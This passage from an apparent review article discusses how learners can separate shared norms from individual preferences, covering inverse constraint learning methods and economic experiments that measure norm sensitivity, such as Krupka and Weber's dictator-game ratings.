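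The experiments therefore show that a learner can infer shared rules when it already knows what everyone wants, but not that it can separate rules from desires. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe the learner as detecting norms from apparent violations of self-interest, which an observer can recognize only if it knows what the person's interests are.

An agent who doesn't care about apples, when offered an apple or an empty square, leaves the apple half the time. The model predicts exactly the same behavior for an apple lover who faces a rule against taking it. A learner who assumes that everyone loves apples would therefore typically be 95% sure of a nonexistent rule after about 50 such choices. Seeing other agents take apples freely would correct the mistake, but if every agent were indifferent, the learner would go on believing in the rule.

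Cranefield and colleagues similarly assume that the observer knows each traveler's destination and, in their experiments, treats all routes to it as equally attractive. If travelers avoided a street because it was ugly, the observer would infer a ban. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude from their review that separating personal from societal norms remains difficult because repeated behavior isn't enough to identify a societal norm. The observer also needs evidence that others expect or enforce the behavior.

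Villin and Dimitrakakis infer each agent's private rewards and altruism, but their model has no rules. To infer both rules and private rewards, a learner in the orchard would have to treat the value each agent places on apples as unknown, and it would need data varied enough to distinguish a low value from a prohibition.

### Letting people differ in compliance

The orchard learner also assumes the same violation cost for all agents, so a theft by a habitual rule-breaker counts as much against a rule as a theft by someone who rarely breaks rules. Giving each agent its own compliance propensity would fix this.

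Suppose the norm has a prior of 0.5, and that people do the act it forbids half the time if there is no norm. If somebody who complies with norms 95% of the time does it, the probability of the norm becomes

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.09

For someone who complies only 60% of the time, 0.40 replaces 0.05 and the result is 0.44. The table also shows what happens if the person refrains.

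| How often the person complies | Probability of the norm after a violation | Probability after compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The person in the last row behaves the same with or without a norm, so the observer learns nothing from them. A group of such people would look exactly like a group with no norm.

Cranefield and colleagues already include a compliance rate, but it is the same for the whole society. Giving each person j their own rate q_j changes their formula to

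P(action | norm) = q_j × P(action | j obeys) + (1 − q_j) × P(action | j ignores the norm)

Here q_j is the chance that the person decides to obey. Someone who ignores the norm may still comply by luck, so the numbers differ from those in the table. With a q_j of 0.95, the chance of a violation is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, and a violation lowers the norm's probability to 0.05 instead of the table's 0.09. With a q_j of 0.6, a violation lowers it to 0.29 instead of 0.44. A modeler therefore has to specify whether a propensity measures decisions to obey or all compliant behavior.

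Newcomers usually don't know who is reliable, so they must infer that too. Suppose half of all people comply 95% of the time and the other half 60%. After a stranger's violation, the probability that the norm exists is 0.31, and the probability that the stranger is in the less reliable half rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If nine other people then comply, these probabilities rise to 0.96 and 0.87, because the violation is now better explained by the stranger's unreliability than by the absence of a norm.

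This also limits how much one person can teach. Five violations by five strangers would lower the norm to 0.02, but five by the same stranger would lower it only to 0.14, because that stranger may just be unreliable. A model that ignores individual differences would treat both cases the same.

Cranefield and colleagues propose using trust in a similar way in future work. An observer would expect trusted agents to comply and would consider who punishes whom. For instance, it could give less weight to an agent who often punishes trusted agents.

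A single propensity per person is still a simplification, since somebody who never takes a neighbor's apples may often forget to clean the river. A separate propensity for each person and rule would be more realistic, but with three companions and 68 rules, the learner would have to estimate 204 propensities, as many quantities as it would have had to estimate without assuming shared rules. A hierarchical model like the one by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues could make this easier by starting each person's estimates at the group's average.

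The learner also can't tell unwillingness from inability using propensities alone. A farmer who chases the cleaner to pay but doesn't catch up in time would look like someone who doesn't take the duty seriously. To judge the farmer fairly, the learner would have to estimate how often a fully willing farmer would catch the cleaner in time.

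## Inverse reinforcement learning with shared constraints and individual rewards

A learner that doesn't know what people want can still identify candidate prohibitions by looking for options that would have served many different aims but that nobody took. For example, a late commuter, a jogger and a birdwatcher would each gain something different from cutting across a lawn. If all three go around it, one shared rule may explain their behavior better than three separate aversions to grass.

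Robotics researchers have developed a family of methods, called inverse constraint learning, that infer constraints from the gains people pass up. The researchers mostly want robots to learn safety limits, such as not breaking plates, rather than social norms. But the problem has the same form, because the limits are shared while the aims differ between people or tasks.

### When the learner knows the goal

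The inference is easiest if the learner knows what each person is trying to do. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give the learner the quantity that each person is minimizing, such as route length. For route length, if someone takes the shortest permitted route, every shorter route to the same destination must break a rule. The method samples these shorter routes, then looks for sets of forbidden cells such that every shorter route passes through at least one forbidden cell and no demonstrated route passes through any.

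A grid of 25 cells has about 34 million possible sets of forbidden cells. The table shows how many remained after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations seen | Sets that fit the routes taken | Sets that also explain the cheaper routes not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ on two cells. No further demonstration could show which set is correct, because no task has a shorter route through just one of those cells.

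If a demonstrator passes up a more efficient route, a learner can infer that something along it is forbidden, but not what. Chou and colleagues therefore also change one point of a demonstrated route at a time. If the changed route is more efficient, the new point must be forbidden. They prove that even with this method, a learner can be certain only about places within one step of a forbidden area's edge. For example, any route through the middle of a lawn also crosses its edge, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why nobody takes that route.

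People don't always find the best route, so the method has to allow for imperfect choices. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly forbidden only if it improved on the driver's route by at least 10%. Smaller improvements counted as weaker evidence that a route was forbidden.

They assume known costs to avoid the ambiguity between a rule's penalty and a person's own aims.

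### One rule across many tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that the learner knows the reward for each task. Its method is a game between two players. One looks for the most rewarding behavior that the current constraint allows. The other changes the constraint to penalize whatever the first player does and the expert doesn't. Over many rounds, the constraint comes to forbid the high-reward behavior that the expert avoided.

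With a single task, this tends to forbid too much. An expert who walks from the door to the kitchen leaves most of the house unvisited, and the second player can ban every unvisited area without contradicting the expert's behavior. Adding other tasks rules out many of these bans because experts then visit other rooms.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. A learner trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and averaging the ten also failed. A learner that fitted one constraint to all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

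Kim and colleagues prove conditions under which experts reveal a constraint exactly. The learner needs as many different optimal experts as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint must keep each expert from getting a higher reward. A grid with 36 cells and four moves would need 144 such experts. They consider these conditions too strict in practice, so they prove instead that a learner that has seen enough tasks will do nearly as well as the experts, and nearly as safely, on average over new tasks of the same kind.

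### Mixing behavior that is known to be safe

In ordinary life, an observer isn't told other people's goals. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid estimating them. They assume that everything the experts do is safe and allow the learner any mixture of the experts' behaviors.

A graph can illustrate the method. Its horizontal axis shows how many times someone crosses the lawn in ten days, and its vertical axis shows how many times they cycle on the footpath. Ann crosses four times and never cycles, Ben cycles six times and never crosses, and Cleo does neither. Their three points form a triangle, which is the convex hull of the observed behavior. If a newcomer crosses twice and cycles three times, their point lies on the edge between Ann's and Ben's, so the learner treats this behavior as safe. Crossing five times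 lies outside the triangle, so the observed behavior doesn't show whether it is allowed.

Crossing four times and cycling six times is also outside the triangle. Ann does the first and Ben does the second, but there might be a limit on the total. If Dev then does both, adding his point turns the triangle into a rectangle, so the learner can do both too.

The mixtures are safe because the method assumes that each rule limits an average amount of something. If Ann and Ben both stay within such a limit, any blend of their behavior does too. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set the learner can guarantee is safe without further assumptions. But many norms don't have this form. For example, if diners must keep the seat they chose on the first day, Ann might always sit by the window and Ben by the door. A newcomer who alternates between the two seats breaks the rule, even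 though her average behavior is a blend of theirs.

The same paper proves that a shared penalty can fail even if the learner knows everyone's rewards. Suppose crossing saves one walker eight minutes every morning and another sixteen, and both cross on the 40% of mornings when they are allowed to. As in the earlier lawn example, a penalty can explain this behavior only if it cancels the time saved, so a shared penalty would have to equal both eight and sixteen minutes. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the constraint a different weight in each task.

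In tests on 10 × 10 grids, the hull method consistently produced safe behavior, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did, not even one that knew the true rewards. In a driving simulator, a learner using the hull method watched cars turn left and right at an intersection and then had to drive straight. It stayed safe, whereas the IRL learner usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with its reward.

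This safety makes the learner cautious. The driving learner needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and when it couldn't find a safe plan, it stopped before the intersection. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to replaying what experts did may do very badly on a new task. The method is a sensible way for a newcomer to a community to stay out of trouble, but it doesn't separate norms from wants, because it would keep the newcomer from doing either what a rule forbids or what nobody happened to want to do.

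### Learning the rule and the wants together

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to recover both. Their learner sees a pile of unlabeled paths from several types of people. Each type has its own reward, and all types obey the same set C of forbidden cells. The probability of a path ξ that avoids C is

P(ξ) = Σ p_k × exp(R_k(ξ)) / Z_k(C)

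The sum runs over the types, where p_k is the share of paths that come from type k and R_k(ξ) is the total reward of the path for that type. Z_k(C) is the sum of exp(R_k) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Each type makes a Boltzmann choice between whole permitted paths, and a path that enters C has probability zero.

The learner has to find the types, their rewards and the forbidden cells at the same time. It starts with random rewards and no constraints, and repeats three steps until the fit stops improving:

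1. It calculates the probability that each path came from each type, given its current estimates.
2. It updates the size of each type, and adjusts each type's reward so that the model spends about as much time on each kind of terrain as the paths that probably belong to that type.
3. It tries out a ban on each cell that no path has visited, and keeps the ban that makes the observed paths most likely. It goes on adding bans until the best remaining one would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold.

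A small example shows why a ban can improve the fit. Three routes cross a park, over grass, over rocks and through a pond. Their rewards are 2, 0 and 1 for grass lovers, and 0, 2 and 1 for rock lovers. Without a ban, Z is e² + e⁰ + e¹, or 11.1, for both types, and a grass lover takes the grass 67% of the time. Banning the pond lowers Z to 8.4 and raises that share to 88%. If nobody in the data used the pond, the ban improves the log-likelihood by ln(11.1 / 8.4), or 0.28 per path. With a threshold of 0.05, the learner adds the ban.

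If the pond were worth −3 to everyone, hardly anyone would go there anyway, and a ban would improve the fit by only 0.006, so the learner would leave it out. Because of the threshold, the learner adds a ban only when the rewards alone predict that people would choose an option noticeably more often than they do.

### The gridworld test

Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. They simulated ten paths by an agent that liked grass and ten by an agent that liked rocks. Both agents headed for the same corner, and neither could enter the water. From the 20 shuffled paths, the learner correctly inferred that one type of agent liked grass, that the other liked rocks, and that water was forbidden.

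On a 5 × 5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If each cell is scored as right or wrong, an error of 0.027 means that about two-thirds of one cell, of the 25 cells, was wrong on average. The earlier methods assume a single type of person, so data from a mix of types put them at a disadvantage.

Separating the types seems to explain little of this improvement. Shah and colleagues also ran their method with only one type, on 50 random data sets. The constraint error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a small difference compared with the variation between data sets. The two-type version fit the paths slightly better. The test still supports the method as a way to find forbidden cells.

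The experiment also leaves out the case that matters most for norms, in which people give up something they want, because both simulated types disliked water. In the park example, a learner that first assigned everyone a reward of −3 for the pond would have no reason to infer a ban. The algorithm updates rewards before constraints in each round, so it could miss a real rule in this way. A better test would include people who like water but still stay out of it.

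### Places nobody had reason to visit

The learner also placed constraints on several cells that had no water. The two types either had no reason to go there or had taken other routes by chance.

This happens because forbidding an unvisited cell never makes the observed paths less likely, since it only removes rival paths. Only the threshold stops the learner from banning every unvisited cell. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2 and got the fewest false constraints with the highest. However, a high threshold also misses real constraints, while a low one mistakes dislikes for prohibitions. False constraints were most common when the learner saw very few paths. The Bayesian learner in the orchard also over-learned rules, though its list of candidates was different.

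Observing people with more varied tastes should help more than observing additional paths by the same people. If a keen swimmer valued the pond in the example at 4 but otherwise shared the grass lover's tastes, that swimmer's choice of the grass would favor a ban by 2.0 on the log scale instead of 0.28. But the learner would first need evidence that this person loves swimming, and it can't get that from their behavior at the pond while the rule keeps them out.

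### Norms that people break

The constraints in this test work like walls. A norm differs because people can break it, and because others may object when they do.

The method by Shah and colleagues treats a cell as possibly forbidden only if nobody has visited it, so a single violation permanently rules out every cell on its path. Suppose 20 walkers each have one chance to step on a forbidden cell and comply 95% of the time. The chance that nobody steps on it is 36%, so the learner would usually miss the norm. With 100 walkers, the chance falls to 0.6%, so more evidence makes the learner less likely to find a norm that nearly everybody follows. The method by Chou and colleagues also treats every cell on a demonstrated route as safe, and the hull method would count each violation as approved behavior.

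*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption by requiring constraints to hold only on average. An average limit of three units of energy, for example, allows an expert to use five on one trip and one on the next. The method alternates between finding the best behavior under the current constraint and changing the constraint. Each change makes the learner's behavior count more against the limit while keeping the expert's average within it. In each of four simple simulated environments, the learned constraint had an error between 0.02 and 0.08, lower than that of either of two comparison methods. On recorded highway traffic, the method learned which combinations of speed and distance drivers avoid.

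This allows occasional violations, but the learner has to know the reward. Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because many combinations of constraint and reward fit the same behavior, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the same reason for the field usually treating rewards as observable. So the methods here either learn individual rewards but assume perfect compliance, or tolerate violations but assume known rewards. Separating real people's norms from their individual wants would require a method that makes neither assumption.

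An average limit is also an odd model of a norm, because it allows occasional violations. A gardener may shout at someone the first time they cross a lawn. None of these methods uses people's reactions to violations as evidence, although those reactions may be the clearest sign that a rule exists.

### Rules in logic or one more reward

Another approach is to learn norms as explicit statements. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, write norms in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their learner searches for short formulas that the observed behavior satisfies much better than random behavior would. It measures a violation by counting the moments one would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply, with later moments counting less. The learner can therefore accept a formula even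 if the observed behavior sometimes violates it.

They argue that ordinary IRL can't learn some norms because its rewards depend only on the current situation. In their example, a robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal gave consent. The patient signals consent on 10% of steps and withdraws it on another 10%. In each of 500 trials, IRL learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, and the resulting robot did the wrong thing on between 30% and 70% of steps.

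Kasenberg and colleagues object to adding the patient's last signal to the description of the situation, because a designer who knows which part of the past matters practically knows the norm already. Including the whole past would make learning intractable, because the robot would never be in the same situation twice. A system could instead add only the memory that each candidate rule needs, which is what their method does.

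This is a good general argument, but the experiment doesn't quite support it. The description of the situation includes whether the robot gave care on the previous step. A robot that has complied so far needs no other memory, because it can obey any new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. A reward for doing so would depend only on the current situation and action.

The IRL learner failed because it could assign rewards only to situations. The robot's next situation depends on its action and on chance, but not on its current situation, so such rewards make care equally attractive in every situation. To test the argument about memory, the experimenters would have to remove the record of the last action or let the IRL learner assign rewards to actions.

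Kasenberg and colleagues say that their method could find the consent rule in principle, but that the search would take a long time. They did test it on the opposite case, agents with random rewards and no norms. In 50 trials on a 4 × 4 grid, following the inferred rules often earned nearly as much reward as the agents themselves earned. They count this in favor of norm inference, because it can predict the behavior of agents that have no norms. But the result also shows why norms and rewards are hard to separate. Logical rules can fit behavior driven by private rewards, just as a reward function can fit behavior driven by norms, so a good fit doesn't show which one produced the behavior.

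In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues take the opposing view that IRL can learn norms. They give each norm its own reward function and learn when each one applies. In their main example, a robot waiter crossing a party on its way to the kitchen should visit guests who want something and avoid disturbing the others. Ordinary IRL must consider every combination of guests' needs, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of guests. With separate reward functions, the running time grows linearly. The robot eventually served guests about as well as the expert did.

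This shows that rewards can handle norms that depend on context, as long as the current context contains everything relevant. It doesn't show that the learned functions are norms, because a waiter who simply enjoys bringing drinks to thirsty guests would produce the same demonstrations, and the learner would infer the same functions.

### Inferring the payoffs a group sets up

The methods so far model agents who already know the rules. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) instead learns from how agents behave while they are still finding out which actions bring high payoffs. It infers a mechanism, a shared rule that determines each agent's payoff from everyone's combined actions. Examples are road tolls that rise with traffic and subsidies for contributing to a public good. An and Du argue that methods that infer a separate reward for each agent confuse the agents' preferences with the payoffs set by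 the mechanism.

In their model, each agent keeps a score Q for every action and updates it after each round:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × u(a)

Here u(a) is the payoff the agent would have received from action a, given what the others did, and α sets how fast the agent learns. Agents mostly make Boltzmann choices based on these scores. The learner looks for the mechanism that makes the whole history of choices most likely. Even then, as in any Boltzmann model, it can recover only differences between payoffs.

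The method recovered these differences well in simulations with up to 300 agents. In tests where the learner assumed the wrong learning settings for the agents, it predicted their behavior under new conditions much less accurately. An and Du add that the method can fail if agents don't explore enough. For example, a fine for something nobody ever tries would be hard to detect.

The model is attractive for studying norms because sanctions work much like a mechanism, in that what a diner suffers for leaving a tray depends on how others react. But the model has no private rewards, so if a diner dislikes leaving trays, the learner will attribute that dislike to the mechanism. This is the opposite of the error that An and Du criticize.

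The history of learning could help correct this. Suppose a newcomer has no preference about trays but joins a canteen where disapproval makes leaving one worse than returning it by 2. With α = 0.25 and Boltzmann choice at β = 1, the chance that the newcomer leaves a tray falls from an initial 50% to 38% after one meal and 20% after four, and eventually approaches 12%. Someone who has always disliked leaving trays by the same amount, in a canteen where nobody minds, would start at 12% and stay there. After a few months the two would behave alike, but an observer could distinguish them by their first week, unless someone had told the newcomer the rule on arrival.

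## Measuring norm sensitivity in economic experiments

Inverse constraint learning has to infer a rule from the same behavior the rule is supposed to explain. Economists can avoid this by asking one group what the norm is and then watching another group choose. The surveyed norm lets them estimate norm sensitivity, the weight people give to norms relative to private reward.

Krupka and Weber introduced a widely used version of this method in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). They studied the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, splits money between themselves and a stranger who has no say. Dictators who cared only about their own money would keep everything, but most give something.

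Krupka and Weber first asked 199 people to rate how socially appropriate each possible division was, using four answers from "very socially inappropriate" (scored as −1) to "very socially appropriate" (1). The raters never played the game. They earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of one randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. A rater who privately saw nothing wrong with keeping everything, but expected the others to rate it inappropriate, would therefore have the best chance of the bonus by rating it inappropriate too.

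Some raters read about the standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and decides how much to give. Others read about a version in which both people start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The same final divisions are possible in both.

| Dictator's share / other's share | Average rating, giving version | Average rating, taking version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
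| $9 / $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 / $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 / $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 / $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

### From ratings to a price

The ratings enter a simple utility function:

U(a) = money(a) + s × N(a)

Here N(a) is the average rating of action a, and s is norm sensitivity, in dollars per unit of appropriateness. This resembles the earlier penalty model, except that actions can be more or less appropriate instead of just breaking a norm or not.

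In the giving version, the rounded ratings are −0.8 for keeping everything and +0.9 for an equal split. Splitting costs the dictator $5 and gains 1.7 units of appropriateness, so a dictator choosing between these two options should split only if one unit is worth more than 5 / 1.7, or about $2.94. The unrounded ratings give $2.99. In the taking version, the gap between the ratings is 1.83, so the threshold is $2.73. A dictator with a sensitivity of $2.83 would keep everything in the giving version and split equally in the taking version, although the amounts of money are the same.

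Krupka and Weber then had 106 new people play as dictators for real money, about half in each version. The dictators divided the bills between two envelopes in private. The table compares their choices with the fitted model's predictions, calculated here from the published estimates and average ratings.

| Amount the other person received | Giving: observed | Giving: predicted | Taking: observed | Taking: predicted |
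|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

As the ratings suggested, dictators in the taking version were more likely to split equally and less likely to compromise. The model predicts the direction of both changes but only about half their size. People who cared only about the final amounts, whether selfishly or altruistically, would have behaved the same in both versions.

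To estimate s, Krupka and Weber assume Boltzmann choice, so the logarithm of the ratio between two options' frequencies is again β times their difference in utility. We can illustrate the method using only the dictators who kept everything or split equally. In the giving version, 16 kept everything and 8 split, so β(5 − 1.67s) should equal ln(16/8). In the taking version, 16 took everything and 18 split, so β(5 − 1.83s) should equal ln(16/18). Solving the two equations gives a sensitivity of about $2.77 per unit. Krupka and Weber use all the options and estimate $2.83 per unit, which makes the full two-unit distance from very inappropriate to very appropriate worth $5.66.

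The model fits dictators who gave between $1 and $4 poorly. Giving the first dollar improves the rating by only 0.16, and with these ratings no value of s makes any of these amounts the best choice. So the model has to treat the choices of nearly half the dictators in the giving version as noisy. Some of these choices would make more sense if an extra dollar mattered less to people who already had several.

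### A quiet exit and a chance to steal

The raters also judged games from earlier experiments, which let Krupka and Weber test whether the same weights explain other people's choices. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with the $10 without the other person learning that there had been a game, and average giving fell by about half. In an experiment by List, dictators divided $5, and in one version they could also take $1 from the other person. Adding this option made equal splits much rarer.

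| Experiment | Ratings that help explain the change | Value of moving from very inappropriate to very appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Krupka and Weber | Keeping more than half is less appropriate if it means taking | $5.66 |
| Lazear, Malmendier and Weber | Keeping everything: −0.80; leaving quietly with everything: −0.07 | $5.68 |
| List | Keeping everything: −0.75 normally, −0.26 if the dictator could have taken $1 | $2.67 |

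The quiet exit shows how much a rating can affect choices. A dictator who can leave with $10 at a rating of −0.07 should prefer an equal split only if a unit of appropriateness is worth more than about $5.30 to them, compared with $2.99 when they have to play. Many people who would share if they had to play should therefore leave, and a majority did.

Krupka and Weber's pooled estimate from all three experiments was $4.95, and the weights did not differ significantly between experiments. But the separate estimates are similar shares of the money at stake, about 57% in each of the first two experiments and 53% in the third, which suggests that people may give up a share of what is available rather than a fixed sum. Krupka and Weber found that weights from the $10 games predict too much fairness in the $5 games, and they expect that much higher stakes would also require different weights.

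### Waiting at a red light

These estimates describe the average person. *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) measured each person's norm sensitivity with a task in which nobody else's money was at stake. Participants guided a stick figure past five red traffic lights. They started with €8 and lost €0.08 per second. Each light turned green after five seconds, but participants could walk on at any time without punishment. The instructions included a rule to wait for green, and following it at all five lights cost €2.

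A purely selfish or purely altruistic person would never wait, because waiting helps nobody. Yet 62.5% of participants waited at every light. The task can't rank these people, since it shows only that following the rule was worth at least €2 to each of them. Participants then played one of four games:

- In the public goods game, four people each received 50 tokens per round and could put them in a group account. Each token in the account paid every member half a token, so the group gained but the contributor lost.
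- In the trust game, one player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return.
- In the dictator game, one player divided €16.
- The ultimatum game was the same, except that the other player could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

| Game | How people who waited longer differed | Where there was no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
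| Public goods | Groups of them kept contributing | Individual contributions in mixed groups |
| Trust | They returned a larger share | Amounts sent |
| Dictator | They gave more | – |
| Ultimatum | The most extreme rule-followers demanded more before accepting | Offers |

The most striking result comes from the public goods game, in which Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped together the people who had waited longest, without telling participants. Both kinds of group began by contributing 58% of their tokens. After ten rounds, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the others 29%. Contributions also declined in randomly mixed groups, where a person's waiting time didn't predict how much they contributed.

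Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, so a rule-follower among free riders can stop contributing without breaking it. They explain the lack of differences in the trust and ultimatum games similarly. Even someone who cares little about norms has reason to make a decent offer if the other player may reject a bad one.

The evidence from the other three games is weaker. The correlation between waiting and giving in the dictator game was only 0.19, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.061), and the difference in the trust game was about as uncertain. In the ultimatum game, waiting time was almost unrelated to the lowest acceptable offer across all participants. The clearest difference was between the seven people at each extreme, who demanded averages of €5 and €2.

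### The task in five countries

Traffic lights may mean different things in different places, so Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) replaced them in *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms*. Participants put virtual balls into two buckets. Each ball earned 10 cents in the yellow bucket and 5 cents in the blue one, but the stated rule was to use the blue one. Following the rule for all 100 balls cost a participant $5.

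The 1,090 participants came from Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States. In every country, many people followed the rule with every ball, and many others never followed it. The table shows how rule-following correlated with behavior in a second task.

| Country | Second task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Giving in a dictator game | 0.51 |
| Netherlands | Giving in a dictator game | 0.42 |
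| Canada | Giving in a dictator game | 0.06 |
| Italy | Unselfish choices between two divisions | 0.41 |
| Turkey | Paying a voluntary tax that the group shared | 0.22 |

Most of these correlations are stronger than the earlier one for traffic lights, but the Canadian result is a clear exception. The task seems to measure something that often carries over to other decisions, but not reliably enough to predict what a particular person will do.

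### Where the ratings come from

A researcher who can measure a new norm for every game can explain almost any behavior after the fact. A theory that predicted the ratings would make the approach easier to refute. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, propose that people judge an outcome by how dissatisfied everyone would be with it. A person's dissatisfaction with outcome x, given that c was also possible, is

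d(x, c) = max(u(c) − u(x), 0)

where u is the person's payoff. Adding this up over all possible outcomes and all the people involved gives the total dissatisfaction. The most appropriate outcome has the lowest total.

Suppose a dictator can divide $10 in whole dollars and keeps $8. The dictator could have had $9 or $10, and falls short of those amounts by 1 + 2 = 3. The other person has $2 and could have had anything up to $10, and falls short of the higher amounts by 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. The total is 39. It is lowest for an equal split, at 30, and highest for keeping everything, at 55. If the dictator can also take a dollar from the other person, doing so becomes the worst outcome, and keeping everything moves up from the bottom of the scale. The ratings for List's experiment changed in the same direction.

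The basic theory, however, is based only on outcomes, so it predicts the same ratings for the giving and taking versions of Krupka and Weber's game. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov account for ownership by giving extra weight to the loss of something a person already has a claim to. They stress that researchers must determine such weights separately and in advance, because otherwise the theory could again fit any result.

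In *On Injunctive Norms*, Juan-Bartroli (2025) proposes that the appropriateness of an action depends on what a person would earn if everyone chose it. Juan-Bartroli tested this theory with 203 raters in Toulouse, who judged actions in seven kinds of game and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer.

The theory correctly predicted which action raters preferred in simple games of coordination and cooperation. It failed in a public goods game in which each euro contributed returned only €0.80 to the group of four. If everyone contributed, everyone would be worse off, yet raters still considered larger contributions more appropriate. Juan-Bartroli therefore adds concern for others to the theory:

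appropriateness = (1 − τ) × own payoff if everyone did the same + τ × others' payoff

where τ is the weight on others.

This makes norm sensitivity harder to measure. Someone with a high private regard for others will tend to choose actions that also get high ratings, and so may look like a norm-follower. The simpler theory has the same problem. Juan-Bartroli proves that a person who gives weight κ to the "what if everyone did that?" payoff, and 1 − κ to their actual payoff, has the same preferences as someone who conforms to a norm with a sensitivity of κ / (1 − κ). So we can't tell from choices alone whether such a person is acting on a private moral conviction or a shared standard.

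### Norms or concern for others

A model that leaves out concern for others may attribute too much generosity to norms. Carpenter shows the reverse mistake in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences* (2022), where leaving out norms leads researchers to overestimate how much people care about helping those who are worse off. A model without norms sorts participants into mostly altruistic types, as earlier research did. When the model includes the appropriateness of each choice, a division into strong altruists and norm-followers describes the participants better.

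Both considerations probably matter. Juan-Bartroli cites 2024 estimates by van Leeuwen and Alger in which a model with both universal reasoning and social preferences fitted choices substantially better than a model with either alone, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. That supports including both terms, but because of the equivalence just described, it doesn't show that the universal reasoning comes from a shared norm.

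*A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) looked more closely at how people differ. Its experiments had 575 participants. In each round, player A could take a bonus that left player B with no points, or give it up so that B had points. In one setting, taking the bonus destroyed B's points. In the other, a lottery had already destroyed them, and taking the bonus meant not helping B recover them. The researchers varied the size of the bonus and the points each player stood to keep.

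In the first experiment, 75 people judged these actions and, as in Krupka and Weber's method, had an incentive to match the majority. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the helpful actions an average of 0.82 and the selfish ones 0.26. They judged destroying points more harshly than not helping, although B ended up with nothing either way. In the second experiment, 70 people chose for themselves, and they took the helpful action only 33% of the time on average. Individuals ranged from never helping to always helping.

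Lugrin and colleagues used computational models of the judgments and choices to sort people into four types. Unconditionally selfish people never help. Cost-sensitive people are selfish when helping is expensive. Efficiency-sensitive people choose whatever gives the two players the most in total, and harm-sensitive people try to avoid hurting the other player. The types also reacted differently to seeing how strongly a group followed or endorsed the norm.

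A single norm-sensitivity number would not capture these differences. Someone sensitive to efficiency and someone sensitive to harm might help equally often in one experiment but behave differently when the bonus exceeds B's loss.

### What raters report

Raters might say what sounds respectable instead of what their group thinks. The bonus gives them a reason not to report their private opinions, but it doesn't fully solve this problem. If they all expect each other to give the respectable answer, giving it is also the best way to win the bonus.

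Some evidence suggests that the ratings capture more than this. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found that the norms were stable across these roles. If raters were mainly defending their own interests, dictators should have been more lenient.

In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied tipping and punctuality, for which norms are known to vary between countries. They asked raters to match the ratings of either other participants from their university or people from a particular country of birth. They report that foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from home, in line with the known differences. This suggests that people can report a particular group's norm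 even when they know more than one.

The ratings are also not predictions of what people will do. In the giving version of the dictator game, 83% of raters called an equal split very appropriate, but only 15% of dictators chose one.

### When people disagree about the norm

An average rating can hide disagreement. In the same game, 43% of raters called giving away all $10 very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate, but the average rating was 0.18, which suggests mild approval. Juan-Bartroli describes two competing norms in the dictator game, one that favors equality and one under which giving more is always better.

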